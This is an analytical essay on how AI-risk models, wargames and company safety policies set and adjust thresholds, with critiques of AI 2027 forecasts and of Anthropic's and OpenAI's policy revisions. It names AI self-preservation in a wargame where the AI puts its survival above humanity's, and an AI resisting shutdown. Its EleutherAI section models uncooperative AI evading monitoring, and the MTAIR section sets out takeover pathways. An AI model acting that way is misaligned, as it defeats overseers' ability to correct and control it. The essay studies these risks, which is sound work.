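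Surveys are a cheaper but less reliable way to monitor skill. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on AI chatbots said their abilities were withering and their confidence was falling. Such complaints might give an early warning, but people can overestimate or underestimate their own skills, so a regulator would still need to test those skills.

### Scoring resilience

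*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a whole country using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock, for example through emergency services and cybersecurity staff. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that reduce the risk, such as security standards and training.

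An AI company could use the results to adjust its safeguards from country to country. Where defences against cyberattacks are weak, for instance, it might make its model refuse more requests that could help an attacker, so the same level of hacking ability would trigger stricter safeguards there than elsewhere.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological risks. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and in the government's own cybersecurity, but did not attempt an overall score. Without a standard for how much resilience is enough, the indicators can help compare countries' preparedness but can't provide a threshold. They also left out loss of control because they considered its definitions too undeveloped. They suggested adding over-reliance on AI and loss of skill later.

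A recent extension, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), fills part of this gap. It assesses how companies that supply AI agents affect society's resilience. Its 16 indicators include how much autonomy the agents have, whether somebody can halt them quickly, whether the company logs what they do, and whether it reports incidents publicly.

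Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 of them. The documents were strong on logging, on giving each agent a verifiable identity and on testing capabilities before release. They contained no commitment to emergency shutdowns and little about disclosing incidents. Microsoft requires further review and safeguards for models in its highest risk tier, which includes fully automated AI research, but does not rule out deploying them. Simons and colleagues observe that coverage was best for safety features that Microsoft can also sell.

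This method assesses only what a company publishes, so it may miss measures that exist or count measures that don't work. The coding is also open to dispute. Simons and colleagues write that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet their table of evidence lists two Microsoft features that contain or block risky actions. They have not yet checked whether independent readers would classify the passages the same way.

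For future scorecards, they suggest grading each indicator by the share of recommended measures that a company covers. Averaging those grades could give a misleading result. A company with excellent logs but no means of stopping its agents might score well overall, although logs mostly help people understand a failure after it happens. A regulator would do better to set a separate minimum for each measure that people would need in an emergency.

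## Combining thresholds in a simulation, scenario or exercise

When a pathway depends on both AI capability and the state of society, designers of simulations have to choose how to combine the two. They can require both to cross a threshold, require only one to do so, or let the risk rise gradually with each. A regulator makes a similar choice by setting a separate minimum for each emergency measure.

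### Gates and smooth risks

A gate is a rule that keeps a pathway closed until some quantity reaches its threshold. If a gate requires both the capability and the social threshold, the designer assumes that each condition is necessary. This suits a pathway in which an AI system resists shutdown and people can't manage without it, because if either condition were missing, people could correct the system or do without it. But the gate excludes any pathway for which one condition is enough. For example, a mediocre system that runs every hospital could cause a disaster through an ordinary fault, and a very capable one might escape from a laboratory in a country that hardly uses AI.

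If crossing either threshold opens the gate, the designer assumes that each condition is sufficient. That makes sense when modelling two pathways at once, such as the fast takeover in *AI 2027* and Kasirzadeh's slow accumulation of damage. The drawback is that the gate opens early, and this can make a safeguard look useless. For example, reducing dependence does not change when the gate opens if capability crosses its threshold first.

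Both rules treat a society just below the threshold as safe and one just above it as exposed. They usually keep the thresholds fixed, although a more capable AI system might do the same damage at a lower level of dependence. The designer also has to decide whether the gate closes again if dependence falls.

A smooth risk has no jump, but the designer has to choose a whole curve instead of a level. The simplest method is to multiply the factors together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this makes every factor necessary, because a zero anywhere makes the total zero, and they want a reason for that assumption on each pathway. An AI system with no access to the internet, for example, can still do harm through a person who acts on its advice. They also give an S-shaped alternative, which for capability *C* and dependence *D* would be

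$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 D + b_{12}\,CD$$

The *b*s set how much each factor counts, and *b*₁₂ raises the score further when both are high. High capability can make up for low dependence. The score never reaches zero, so a designer who thinks an outcome is impossible under some conditions has to add that rule separately. Very large *b*s make the curve so steep that it works like a gate. Sienicki and Sienicki have not calibrated the coefficients, and they stress that the score is not a probability.

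### An invented example with two thresholds

All the numbers in this example are invented. AI capability doubles every 4 months and must reach 32 times its starting level, which takes five doublings, or 20 months. Dependence is the share of essential services that could not run without AI. It starts at 10%, rises by one percentage point a month and must reach 40%, which takes 30 months. The simulation runs for 48 months.

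| Dependence threshold | Month dependence reaches it | Gate that needs both opens | Gate that needs either opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | Month 20 | Month 15 |
| 40% | 30 | Month 30 | Month 20 |
| 70% | 60 | Never in this run | Month 20 |

When the gate requires both thresholds to be crossed, the later crossing decides the date and the other threshold has no effect. With a dependence threshold of 40%, the date is month 30. Capability is about 181 times its starting level by then, so the designer could set the capability threshold at 32 or anywhere else up to 181 without changing the date. With a dependence threshold of 25% and a capability threshold of 32, capability decides the date, and any dependence threshold up to 30% gives the same result.

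The "never" result also depends on the simulation ending at month 48. Dependence would reach 70% in month 60, which would open the pathway.

Suppose the designer considers the three dependence thresholds equally likely. Running the simulation with only the middle one would be a mistake, because the chance that the pathway is open is one-third from month 20 and two-thirds from month 30. With many possible thresholds, these steps would blur into a smooth curve, even though the pathway would still open abruptly at whichever threshold was right. A smooth risk curve can therefore represent either uncertainty about where a threshold lies or a danger that grows gradually. Better measurement would sharpen the curve only in the first case.

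### The same example with a smooth risk

Now replace the gate with a risk in each month *t*:

$$h(t) = 1\% \times \frac{t}{20} \times \frac{10+t}{40}$$

The first fraction is the number of doublings so far divided by five, the old threshold. The second is dependence divided by its old threshold of 40%. If both quantities were at their old thresholds, the risk would be 1% a month.

There is no longer a date on which the gate opens. The monthly risk is 0.75% in month 20, 1.5% in month 30 and about 3.5% in month 48. The chance that the catastrophe has happened reaches 15% by the end of month 29 and 47% by the end of the run. About a third of the total risk therefore comes by the end of month 29, before the gate that needed both thresholds would have opened.

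The dependence level matters less in the smooth version than it did with the gate, where a level of 70% removed the pathway altogether. Replacing the 40 in the formula with 25 raises the 48-month probability from 47% to 64%, and replacing it with 70 lowers it to 30%. But the smooth version depends heavily on the 1%, which is just as invented, and halving it would lower the 47% to 27%. The gate determines only when the catastrophe becomes possible, so it would need a similar number to produce a probability.

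How the factors combine matters most when someone uses the simulation to judge a policy. Suppose a government holds dependence at 10% from the start. The last row of this table adds the two factors, each with half the weight, instead of multiplying them, so the risk is again 1% a month when both are at their thresholds.

| Rule | Without the policy | With dependence held at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that needs both | Opens in month 30 | Never opens |
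| Gate that needs either | Opens in month 20 | Opens in month 20 |
| Smooth risk, factors multiplied | 47% by month 48 | 14% by month 48 |
| Smooth risk, factors added | 40% by month 48 | 30% by month 48 |

The same policy can succeed completely, partly or not at all, depending on a modelling choice that a summary of the results might not mention.

All four versions also let capability and dependence grow independently, which is probably wrong. In the enrichment paradox model, for instance, people delegate more because AI has become better than they are. A policy that slowed capability would then slow dependence too.

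### EleutherAI's model of governability

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model that has no gates. It divides the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI into two stocks. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and passes the same tendency on to them. The uncooperative share starts at 5%.

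Uncooperative labour grows by reproducing itself and by "leaking" from cooperative AI and human developers, who produce some uncooperative systems by accident. Three other stocks determine how much of it people catch: problems that developers have documented but not fixed, problems they have fixed, and ways of escaping detection. At the start, monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour and fixes cover about 28%.

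Once human labour is a negligible part of the total, the central version of the model gives

$$\text{new uncooperative work} = (1-O)\,\big[\,k\,(1-q) + q\,\big]$$

where *q* is the present uncooperative share, *k* is the leakage rate and *O* is the share of misbehaviour that fixes cover. The uncooperative share stops rising when its share of new work equals *q*. With EleutherAI's central leakage rate of 0.062, this happens at about 25%. By then evasion has cut the share that fixes cover to roughly 19%, so new uncooperative work comes to 0.81 × (0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25), or 0.24. Filters throw away about 4% of all output, and 0.24 divided by 0.96 is 25%.

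The model measures time by growth in AI labour instead of in months, so fast and slow takeoffs follow the same path at different speeds. On EleutherAI's estimate of the growth rate, AI labour matches human labour after about a year, and nothing special happens at that point. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later. EleutherAI concludes that there is no discrete "handoff" at which people keep or lose control. If that is right, a gate set at the point where AI matches human researchers would be arbitrary.

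The smoothness is partly assumed, however, because the model holds leakage and the other rates constant. To represent *AI 2027*, EleutherAI raises leakage abruptly to 0.9 when Agent-4 arrives, and uncooperative labour then takes over almost completely. Keeping its share to just over 10% would take about 30 times as much monitoring and fixing.

Since nobody knows the rates, EleutherAI ran the model many times with seven parameters drawn at random.

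| Parameter | Central value | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | 0.006–0.22, with 18% of draws from 0.22–0.95 |
| Leakage from human developers | 0.062 | 0.045–0.085 |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | 0.73–5.48 |
| How well uncooperative AI reproduces itself, compared with cooperative AI | 1 | 0.85–1.35 |
| Share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers now | 50% | 30–90% |
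| Share it covers in the long run | 50% | 5–95% |
| AI's productivity at monitoring, compared with people's | 1 | 0.33–3 |

EleutherAI classes a run as high-risk if the uncooperative share ends above 10%, a threshold it says it chose "somewhat arbitrarily". One reason to set the threshold low is that the model becomes unreliable once uncooperative AI is strong enough to fight back. At 10%, 35% of the runs stay contained. Of the high-risk runs, 12% never reach 20%, so raising the threshold to 20% would increase the contained share only modestly, to about 43%. But a 30% threshold would change EleutherAI's central path from a failure to a success.

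The 35% is the share of draws that end well, and it depends on the ranges in the table. For example, the range for self-reproduction averages 1.1 although its central value is 1, which makes failure more likely. The model also assumes that nobody changes policy as the danger grows. A larger problem is that EleutherAI treats all of today's observed misbehaviour as able to pass itself on to later systems, while acknowledging that most of it can't. If only a tenth can, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5% instead of 25%. Letting leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time worsens the results, cutting the contained share to between 20% and 29%.

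The model is more useful for comparing measures and signals. On the central path, tripling the effort on monitoring keeps the uncooperative share under 10%. Achieving the same result by fixing known problems faster takes a sixfold increase. However fast the fixes are, the share doesn't fall below about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have noticed.

In the model, observed misbehaviour could also serve as an early warning. If it is no higher than today when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%; if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. These figures imply that it is no higher than today in only about a fifth of runs. Even then, this is only weak evidence of a good outcome, because every good path in the sample has a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it.

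### The MTAIR map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project mostly uses gates. Its researchers mapped the hypotheses in debates about AI catastrophe, with arrows showing which hypotheses depend on others. The map starts with "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can do what people can.

One group of outcomes requires a misaligned AI project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. For this to happen, the AI must arrive, and its developers must fail to align it in advance and be unable to correct it afterwards. Governments and rival systems must then also fail to stop the project from amassing power.

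The map contains three other failure modes, in which nobody gains such an advantage:

- In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, until civilisation can no longer change course.
- In a correlated automation failure, many systems seek influence and together take power from people.
- In "extreme Moloch", people use AI to compete so hard that they destroy most of what they value.

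Slow-rolling catastrophe and correlated automation failure both require misaligned AI. They probably also require a society that depends on it, since otherwise people might be able to switch the systems off. Extreme Moloch requires neither condition. The map therefore uses gates that require every condition within a pathway, while any one pathway is enough for a catastrophe. This structure is worth copying in a scenario because it makes dependence necessary only in the pathways where it matters.

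In one part of the map, a project counts as having taken over once it produces more than half of the world's output, even if it never attacked anyone. A hypothetical project that starts with 0.1% of world output and doubles in size relative to everyone else every three months would need about ten doublings, or two and a half years, to reach that threshold. It would take over only if no rival caught up before then. MTAIR's researchers treat half of world output as an upper limit on what a takeover requires, because people with far fewer resources have seized countries through political manipulation.

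They also think the map's logic is more binary than they can justify. For example, it leaves out both recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some AI systems are aligned.

### Who decides in a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people make some of the decisions that a model would represent with equations. Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about competition over AI, began with very few rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players took roles such as a president or a technology executive and could try anything they liked. Each turn covered one or two years. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers, and announced the new state of the world.

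One of these games ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, well above the 11.9% in the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues. Yet people were mostly content, because they received a basic income. The game had three players, for the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator determined technological progress and the effects of the players' actions, so the 17.1% is not a precise estimate. Still, a gate based only on unemployment would have opened a pathway in this game even though there was no crisis.

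A later version has rules for research. Players allocate a limited supply of AI "talent" to projects and roll one die for each unit. Later technologies unlock only after progress on earlier ones, so players must pass a series of thresholds to reach any advanced capability. The game represents social conditions much more crudely, using a single number called "world chaos" for global instability, including the harm done when excitement about AI distracts governments from other problems.

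The AI Futures Project's game, by contrast, fixes the AI's capabilities in advance. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session in which he played the AI. About a dozen people took part, with one playing the US president and another representing the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was a system that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

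| | Intelligence Rising, free-form | Intelligence Rising, with rules | AI Futures Project's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a capability arrives | The facilitator decides | Players invest and dice decide, in a fixed order | It follows the *AI 2027* forecast |
| How a crisis develops | The facilitator judges the players' actions | Players' actions, with "world chaos" as a measure of instability | Players' choices, including the AI's, with a facilitator as guide |

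The difference affects what players can learn. The AI Futures Project's game can show them how little time the forecast leaves for negotiation, but not whether superhuman AI will arrive by a given date, because the forecast fixes that in advance. The outcome can also change greatly when the designers change the social conditions. In one variant a cautious American government led an international pause and the humans won easily, while in another only China was cautious and the AIs won easily.

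Both games also make it easier to know whether a threshold has been crossed, because players don't have to argue about whether a capability has arrived if a facilitator announces it. In an exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, including those an American company made when it asked for government support. This is closer to real life, where people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

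Organisers mostly make modest claims for these games. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped to develop *Intelligence Rising*, says on its page about the game that decision-makers can use it to stress-test their assumptions and get a better sense of what the gradual development of AI might mean. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project's advertisement for a developer, says that players found the project's game useful for building their own models of how AI will go. The project hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version in which language models take the other roles. One person who replied to the advertisement asked for a written account of the rules, having found very little about them in public. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of a result comes from the players and how much from the settings.

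There is some evidence that role-play can improve forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, in which groups who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than experts or novices who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. But that research was about predicting people's decisions, so it gives no reason to trust a facilitator's guess about when a capability will arrive. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues also draw on facilitators' experiences in their later account of Intelligence Rising, and facilitators are not impartial judges of what a game has taught.

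### Exploring consequences and estimating probabilities

A simulation can show what would follow from a set of assumptions. In the invented example, the pathway opens in month 30 if it requires both thresholds to be met and the numbers are right. Running the simulation a thousand times would give month 30 every time, but that would not show how likely that date is.

Adding dice doesn't solve this. If a designer decides that four of a die's six faces give the AI misaligned values, about two-thirds of the games will feature a misaligned AI, which the designer could have worked out without playing. EleutherAI's 35% is more sophisticated because the parameters interact in ways that are hard to foresee, but it also depends on ranges that somebody chose.

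To estimate a probability, a designer needs evidence for the chance of each input and for how the inputs combine. The event also needs a definition and a deadline, because "loss of control" is too vague to have a probability. A event such as "an AI system keeps running for a month after its developer tries to shut it down, before 2030" could have one. Ideally, the designer would also have used the model to predict something that people could check. EleutherAI has begun to do this. Its model implies that newer tests should find more misbehaviour in an old AI system than earlier tests did, and scores that Anthropic published fit that pattern. This supports the detection part of the model, but it doesn't test the leakage rate or the long-run share.

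A tabletop exercise can produce a narrower estimate of how people act once the scenario is under way. Suppose 30 groups play the same game and 20 fail to agree on a pause in time. The failure rate is 67%, plus or minus about 17 percentage points. That rate applies to similar players under the same rules, whereas real presidents have more advisers, more to lose and more than half an hour to decide. A careful organiser would report that most groups failed to agree on a pause in time when AI advanced at the pace of *AI 2027*, and would leave the probability of that pace to a separate forecast.

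## How thresholds get tuned to a wanted result, and how to check

Every forecast of AI's pace, and every threshold in a safety framework or economic model, depends on numbers that people chose, often with a result in mind. A company would rather not find that its new model needs expensive safeguards, and a forecaster known for predicting early dates may be slow to accept a later one.

### Calibration, revision and tuning

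Calibration means choosing a model's numbers to fit evidence, as Korinek and Suh did when they picked a starting share of automated tasks that matched the labour share. Honest revision means changing a number after learning something relevant to why it was chosen. Tuning means choosing a number because of the result it gives.

The new number alone doesn't show which of these happened. It helps to ask whether the same people, with equally good evidence, would have made a change that moved the result the other way.

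Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards once a model can complete half the tasks in a 100-task hacking test, and its new model completes 55. The staff are surprised, look for faults in the test, and find 15 tasks whose answers had leaked into the training data, 14 of which the model had completed. Without those 15 tasks, its score is 41 out of 85, or 48%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The staff were right to drop the leaked tasks, but they stopped looking once the score fell below half. If they had kept looking, they would have found another 10 tasks that no model could complete because the software was broken. Dropping those too would have raised the score to 41 out of 75, or 55%.

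The staff in this example tuned the result, perhaps without noticing, by choosing when to stop looking for errors. Nobody lied, and the correction was justified. A group that hoped to show danger could tune the result in the other direction by removing only the broken tasks, which would raise the score to 61%.

### The curve behind AI 2027

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* prompted an unusually detailed dispute of this kind. The model forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. Its simpler version extrapolated METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%, until it reached a level the forecaster considered sufficient. Lifland set that level at 10 years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half.

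Both gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The mathematics of this curve drew the strongest objection from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, written under a pseudonym by a computational physicist. If the first doubling takes a time $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

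$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

This never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, however large *n* is. The forecasters' central values were 4.5 months for $T_0$ and 10% for $\alpha$, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts and whatever level it has to reach. The table applies the formula, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. It leaves out the speed-up that the full model adds for AI's help with research.

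| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 minutes | 1 trillion years | 238 | 44.8 |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the superhuman coder by more than two years with a constant doubling time, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve. The 10% matters far more, because the limit would be 90 months at 5% and under two years at 20%. Yet the model included no uncertainty about the 10%, and the caption of a graph publicising the forecast gave the figure as 15%.

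METR had measured only 11 models, too few to single out this curve. As titotal showed, another curve with three adjustable numbers fitted those points equally well. It predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the fitted superexponential curve had already reached infinity. Six curves, each relying on a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data, gave arrival times for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never.

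The forecasters preferred a second version of the model, which began with AI's scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. To estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human score, they fitted a curve to the scores and assumed it would level off at 2.0. They reported that moving this ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 hardly changed the forecast. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached 1.5. The simulations also didn't use the fitted curve. The forecasters entered the dates by hand, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, whereas the curve had given early 2026 to early 2027.

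Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland agreed that the publicity graph did not represent the model, withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve and paid the critic $500. He accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found the proposed alternative less plausible. He argued that a forecast limited to what could be determined from the data would leave out factors that matter a great deal. He also said he had tried not to fit the numbers to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent without meaning to.

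*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that the critique sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This has some merit, because a feedback loop that has barely started will hardly show in that data. But then the forecast depends on the argument for the feedback loop, and a graph of past data adds little support.

### How the forecast moved afterwards

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. About two years of a five-year difference came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. Updated estimates of other numbers, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need for computing to run experiments each added about a year. Some of the change came from correcting mistakes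 in the old model, which had overlooked diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. The group says these improvements moved its forecast more than new evidence did.

This looks like honest revision, because the group had become famous for its 2027 forecast and its corrections made that date look too early. By November 2026, faster progress had led the group to forecast 2027 again for an AI that replaces human researchers. The original date may prove roughly right even though the model that produced it was faulty.

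A change in April 2026 is harder to classify. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than he had assumed. Another was that he cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

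The cut could be justified, because a shorter horizon may be enough to automate coding if a model with a given horizon proves more useful than expected. But the same model's measured horizon had also been used to estimate the faster trend, so one piece of evidence moved the date twice. Other people also can't check how impressed Kokotajlo was the way they could check a test score.

The group's next update relied less on the required horizon. The new method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *U* is the uplift now, *U\** the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and *D* the time in which *U* − 1 doubles, automation arrives after

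$$t = D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

With Kokotajlo's medians of 2, 20 and 5 months, this gives 21 months. He got similar dates by extrapolating time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and the agreement made him more confident. But the three methods weren't independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, because he guessed the inputs to all of them and already had a date in mind. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that subconscious bias could have affected the choices. Its forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their numbers, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his, so readers may want to give Lifland's estimate less weight.

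### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI R&D several times, and its models have come closer to it throughout.

| Version of the policy | Threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper level: dramatically accelerates AI development |
| February 2026 | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
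| April 2026 | Clarified: the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replaces all research staff, or the pace of progress actually doubles and automation is a plausible cause |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped that threshold. The main duty attached to it, to show that the company had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals, still applies under a separate threshold for AI systems that have the opportunity to commit sabotage. But the policy no longer commits the company to determining whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, which is a fairly concrete question.

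Critics were troubled by how Anthropic had answered that question for Opus 4.6. The model had passed most of the automated tests. On one programming task it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, against a threshold of 300-fold. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* recounts that 11 of them thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, some of whose other answers had seemed inconsistent. It recorded that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of 16.

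The passages Mowshowitz quotes describe no follow-up with the other 11, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. This resembles the invented company's decision to stop looking for faults once its score had fallen below half. Mowshowitz also objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 had thought there was a 30% chance, the result would still have been none out of 16, even though a 30% chance is far too high to rule replacement out.

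In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated R&D posed very little catastrophic risk. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had judged from the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported in the months since the model's release that the model had automated research in any key field.

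Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument could not establish it. If the next model is more dangerous, another weak staff survey might still produce the same reassuring result. METR recommended a better survey and earlier indicators of a change in the pace of research.

### What Anthropic promised to do at the threshold

A company can also keep a threshold but change what it must do when a model reaches it. In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, this commitment included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends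 for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time a laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

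Anthropic also says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Defining them that way would have been tuning, and Anthropic deserves some credit for openly changing its promises instead. The practical effect is similar, though, since either approach lets development continue.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the rewrite abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, believes such specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already said of Opus 4.6 that the original policy would probably have required Anthropic to pause development.

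In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter security standard must stop. It reasoned that the main danger from biological weapons came from many outside users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning fits the threat model, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first activated it.

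A year later Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February 2026 version covered models that could "significantly help" a well-supported team cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The later version lowers the required severity to catastrophes comparable to COVID-19, but it raises the required capability, because the model must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist.

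In July Anthropic made explicit that meeting the threshold requires the total pace of progress to rise. Its reason, that the threshold was meant to capture the start of self-reinforcing progress, is sound. However, the company settled the wording only weeks before its private estimate of the pace came out just under two, and it must already have had some idea of how fast its models were improving. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have made an equally well-argued change if that change had put it over the threshold.

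### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI made comparable changes in April 2025, when its current *Preparedness Framework* replaced a test version from December 2023. The test version treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself as one way to reach the Critical level for autonomy, but the current version treats that ability only as a subject for research. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its product usage rules. The new criteria explain that decision, since they require a tracked harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI wrote and applied the criteria in the same document, so a reader can't tell whether the criteria or the decision came first.

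OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions make it harder to relax the requirements quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Adler, a former employee, pointed out that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of every fine-tuned version of a model (one given extra training for a particular use) and had left this out of its list of changes.

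### Climate models and a recession rule

Economists have long argued about tuned models. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Robert Pindyck examined models that estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus's estimate of around $20 or less justified only modest initial cuts in emissions, while Nicholas Stern's estimate of more than $200 justified drastic cuts. Pindyck argued that if the two had swapped inputs, they would have roughly swapped results.

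The discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones, accounts for much of the gap. At 1.4% a year, roughly Stern's rate, $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth about $250 billion today. At 4%, closer to what Nordhaus used, it is worth about $20 billion. Both men could reach their results honestly. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people because they are born later, and Nordhaus thought the rate should reflect the returns people actually earn on investments.

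Pindyck's second objection applies more directly to AI. The models contain an equation for economic damage at each level of warming, but nobody has observed what extreme warming does to a modern economy, so the modeller has to invent that part of the equation. Pindyck (2017) later rejected the usual remedy of drawing uncertain numbers at random and running the model thousands of times. If nobody knows the right range for a number, the spread of results only reflects the ranges that the modeller chose. EleutherAI's 35% figure for the chance of containing uncooperative AI has the same weakness.

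Defenders of climate models reply that governments must set some price on carbon, and that an explicit model is at least open to criticism. This reply is good for small amounts of warming, where there is evidence to calibrate the equations. It is weaker for catastrophes, which Pindyck thought were the most important outcomes and the ones the models were least informative about.

The Sahm rule shows that a threshold can go wrong even with good evidence. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed an automatic trigger for sending people money at the start of a recession. Payments would begin when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Sahm chose the half-point from past data, and it matched all seven American recessions between 1970 and 2009.

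In July 2024 the three-month average reached 4.13%, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60%. That met the threshold, but no recession followed, and the economy grew by 2.8% that year. Shortly before the figures came out, Sahm warned that the rule might mislead this time, because immigration and workers returning after the pandemic were expanding the labour force, which accounted for part of the rise in unemployment. In November 2026, by contrast, a shrinking labour force pushed unemployment down.

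Sahm had calibrated the rule honestly, and her doubts were more credible because she stated them before the result was known. The rule failed because unemployment had begun to rise for a different reason than in most of the recessions it had caught. It also rested on only seven cases. A rule that misses a third of all recessions would still catch seven in a row about 6% of the time, and a perfect record is more likely when someone has chosen the threshold to fit those seven.

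### Seven checks

The order matters, because the first check is impossible once anybody has seen the results.

1. Write down the threshold and the reason for it before seeing results. This catches people who move the line after a model has crossed it. The document should also specify which faults in a test the staff will look for, and they should look for all of them whatever the score. That would have stopped the invented company from dropping only the leaked tasks.

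2. Publish every free parameter, including those that somebody set by hand. This exposes choices that look like findings, such as the fixed 10% in the *AI 2027* model. The shape of a curve is a choice too. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed by a factor of ten, but because both had published their discount rates, other economists could see why.

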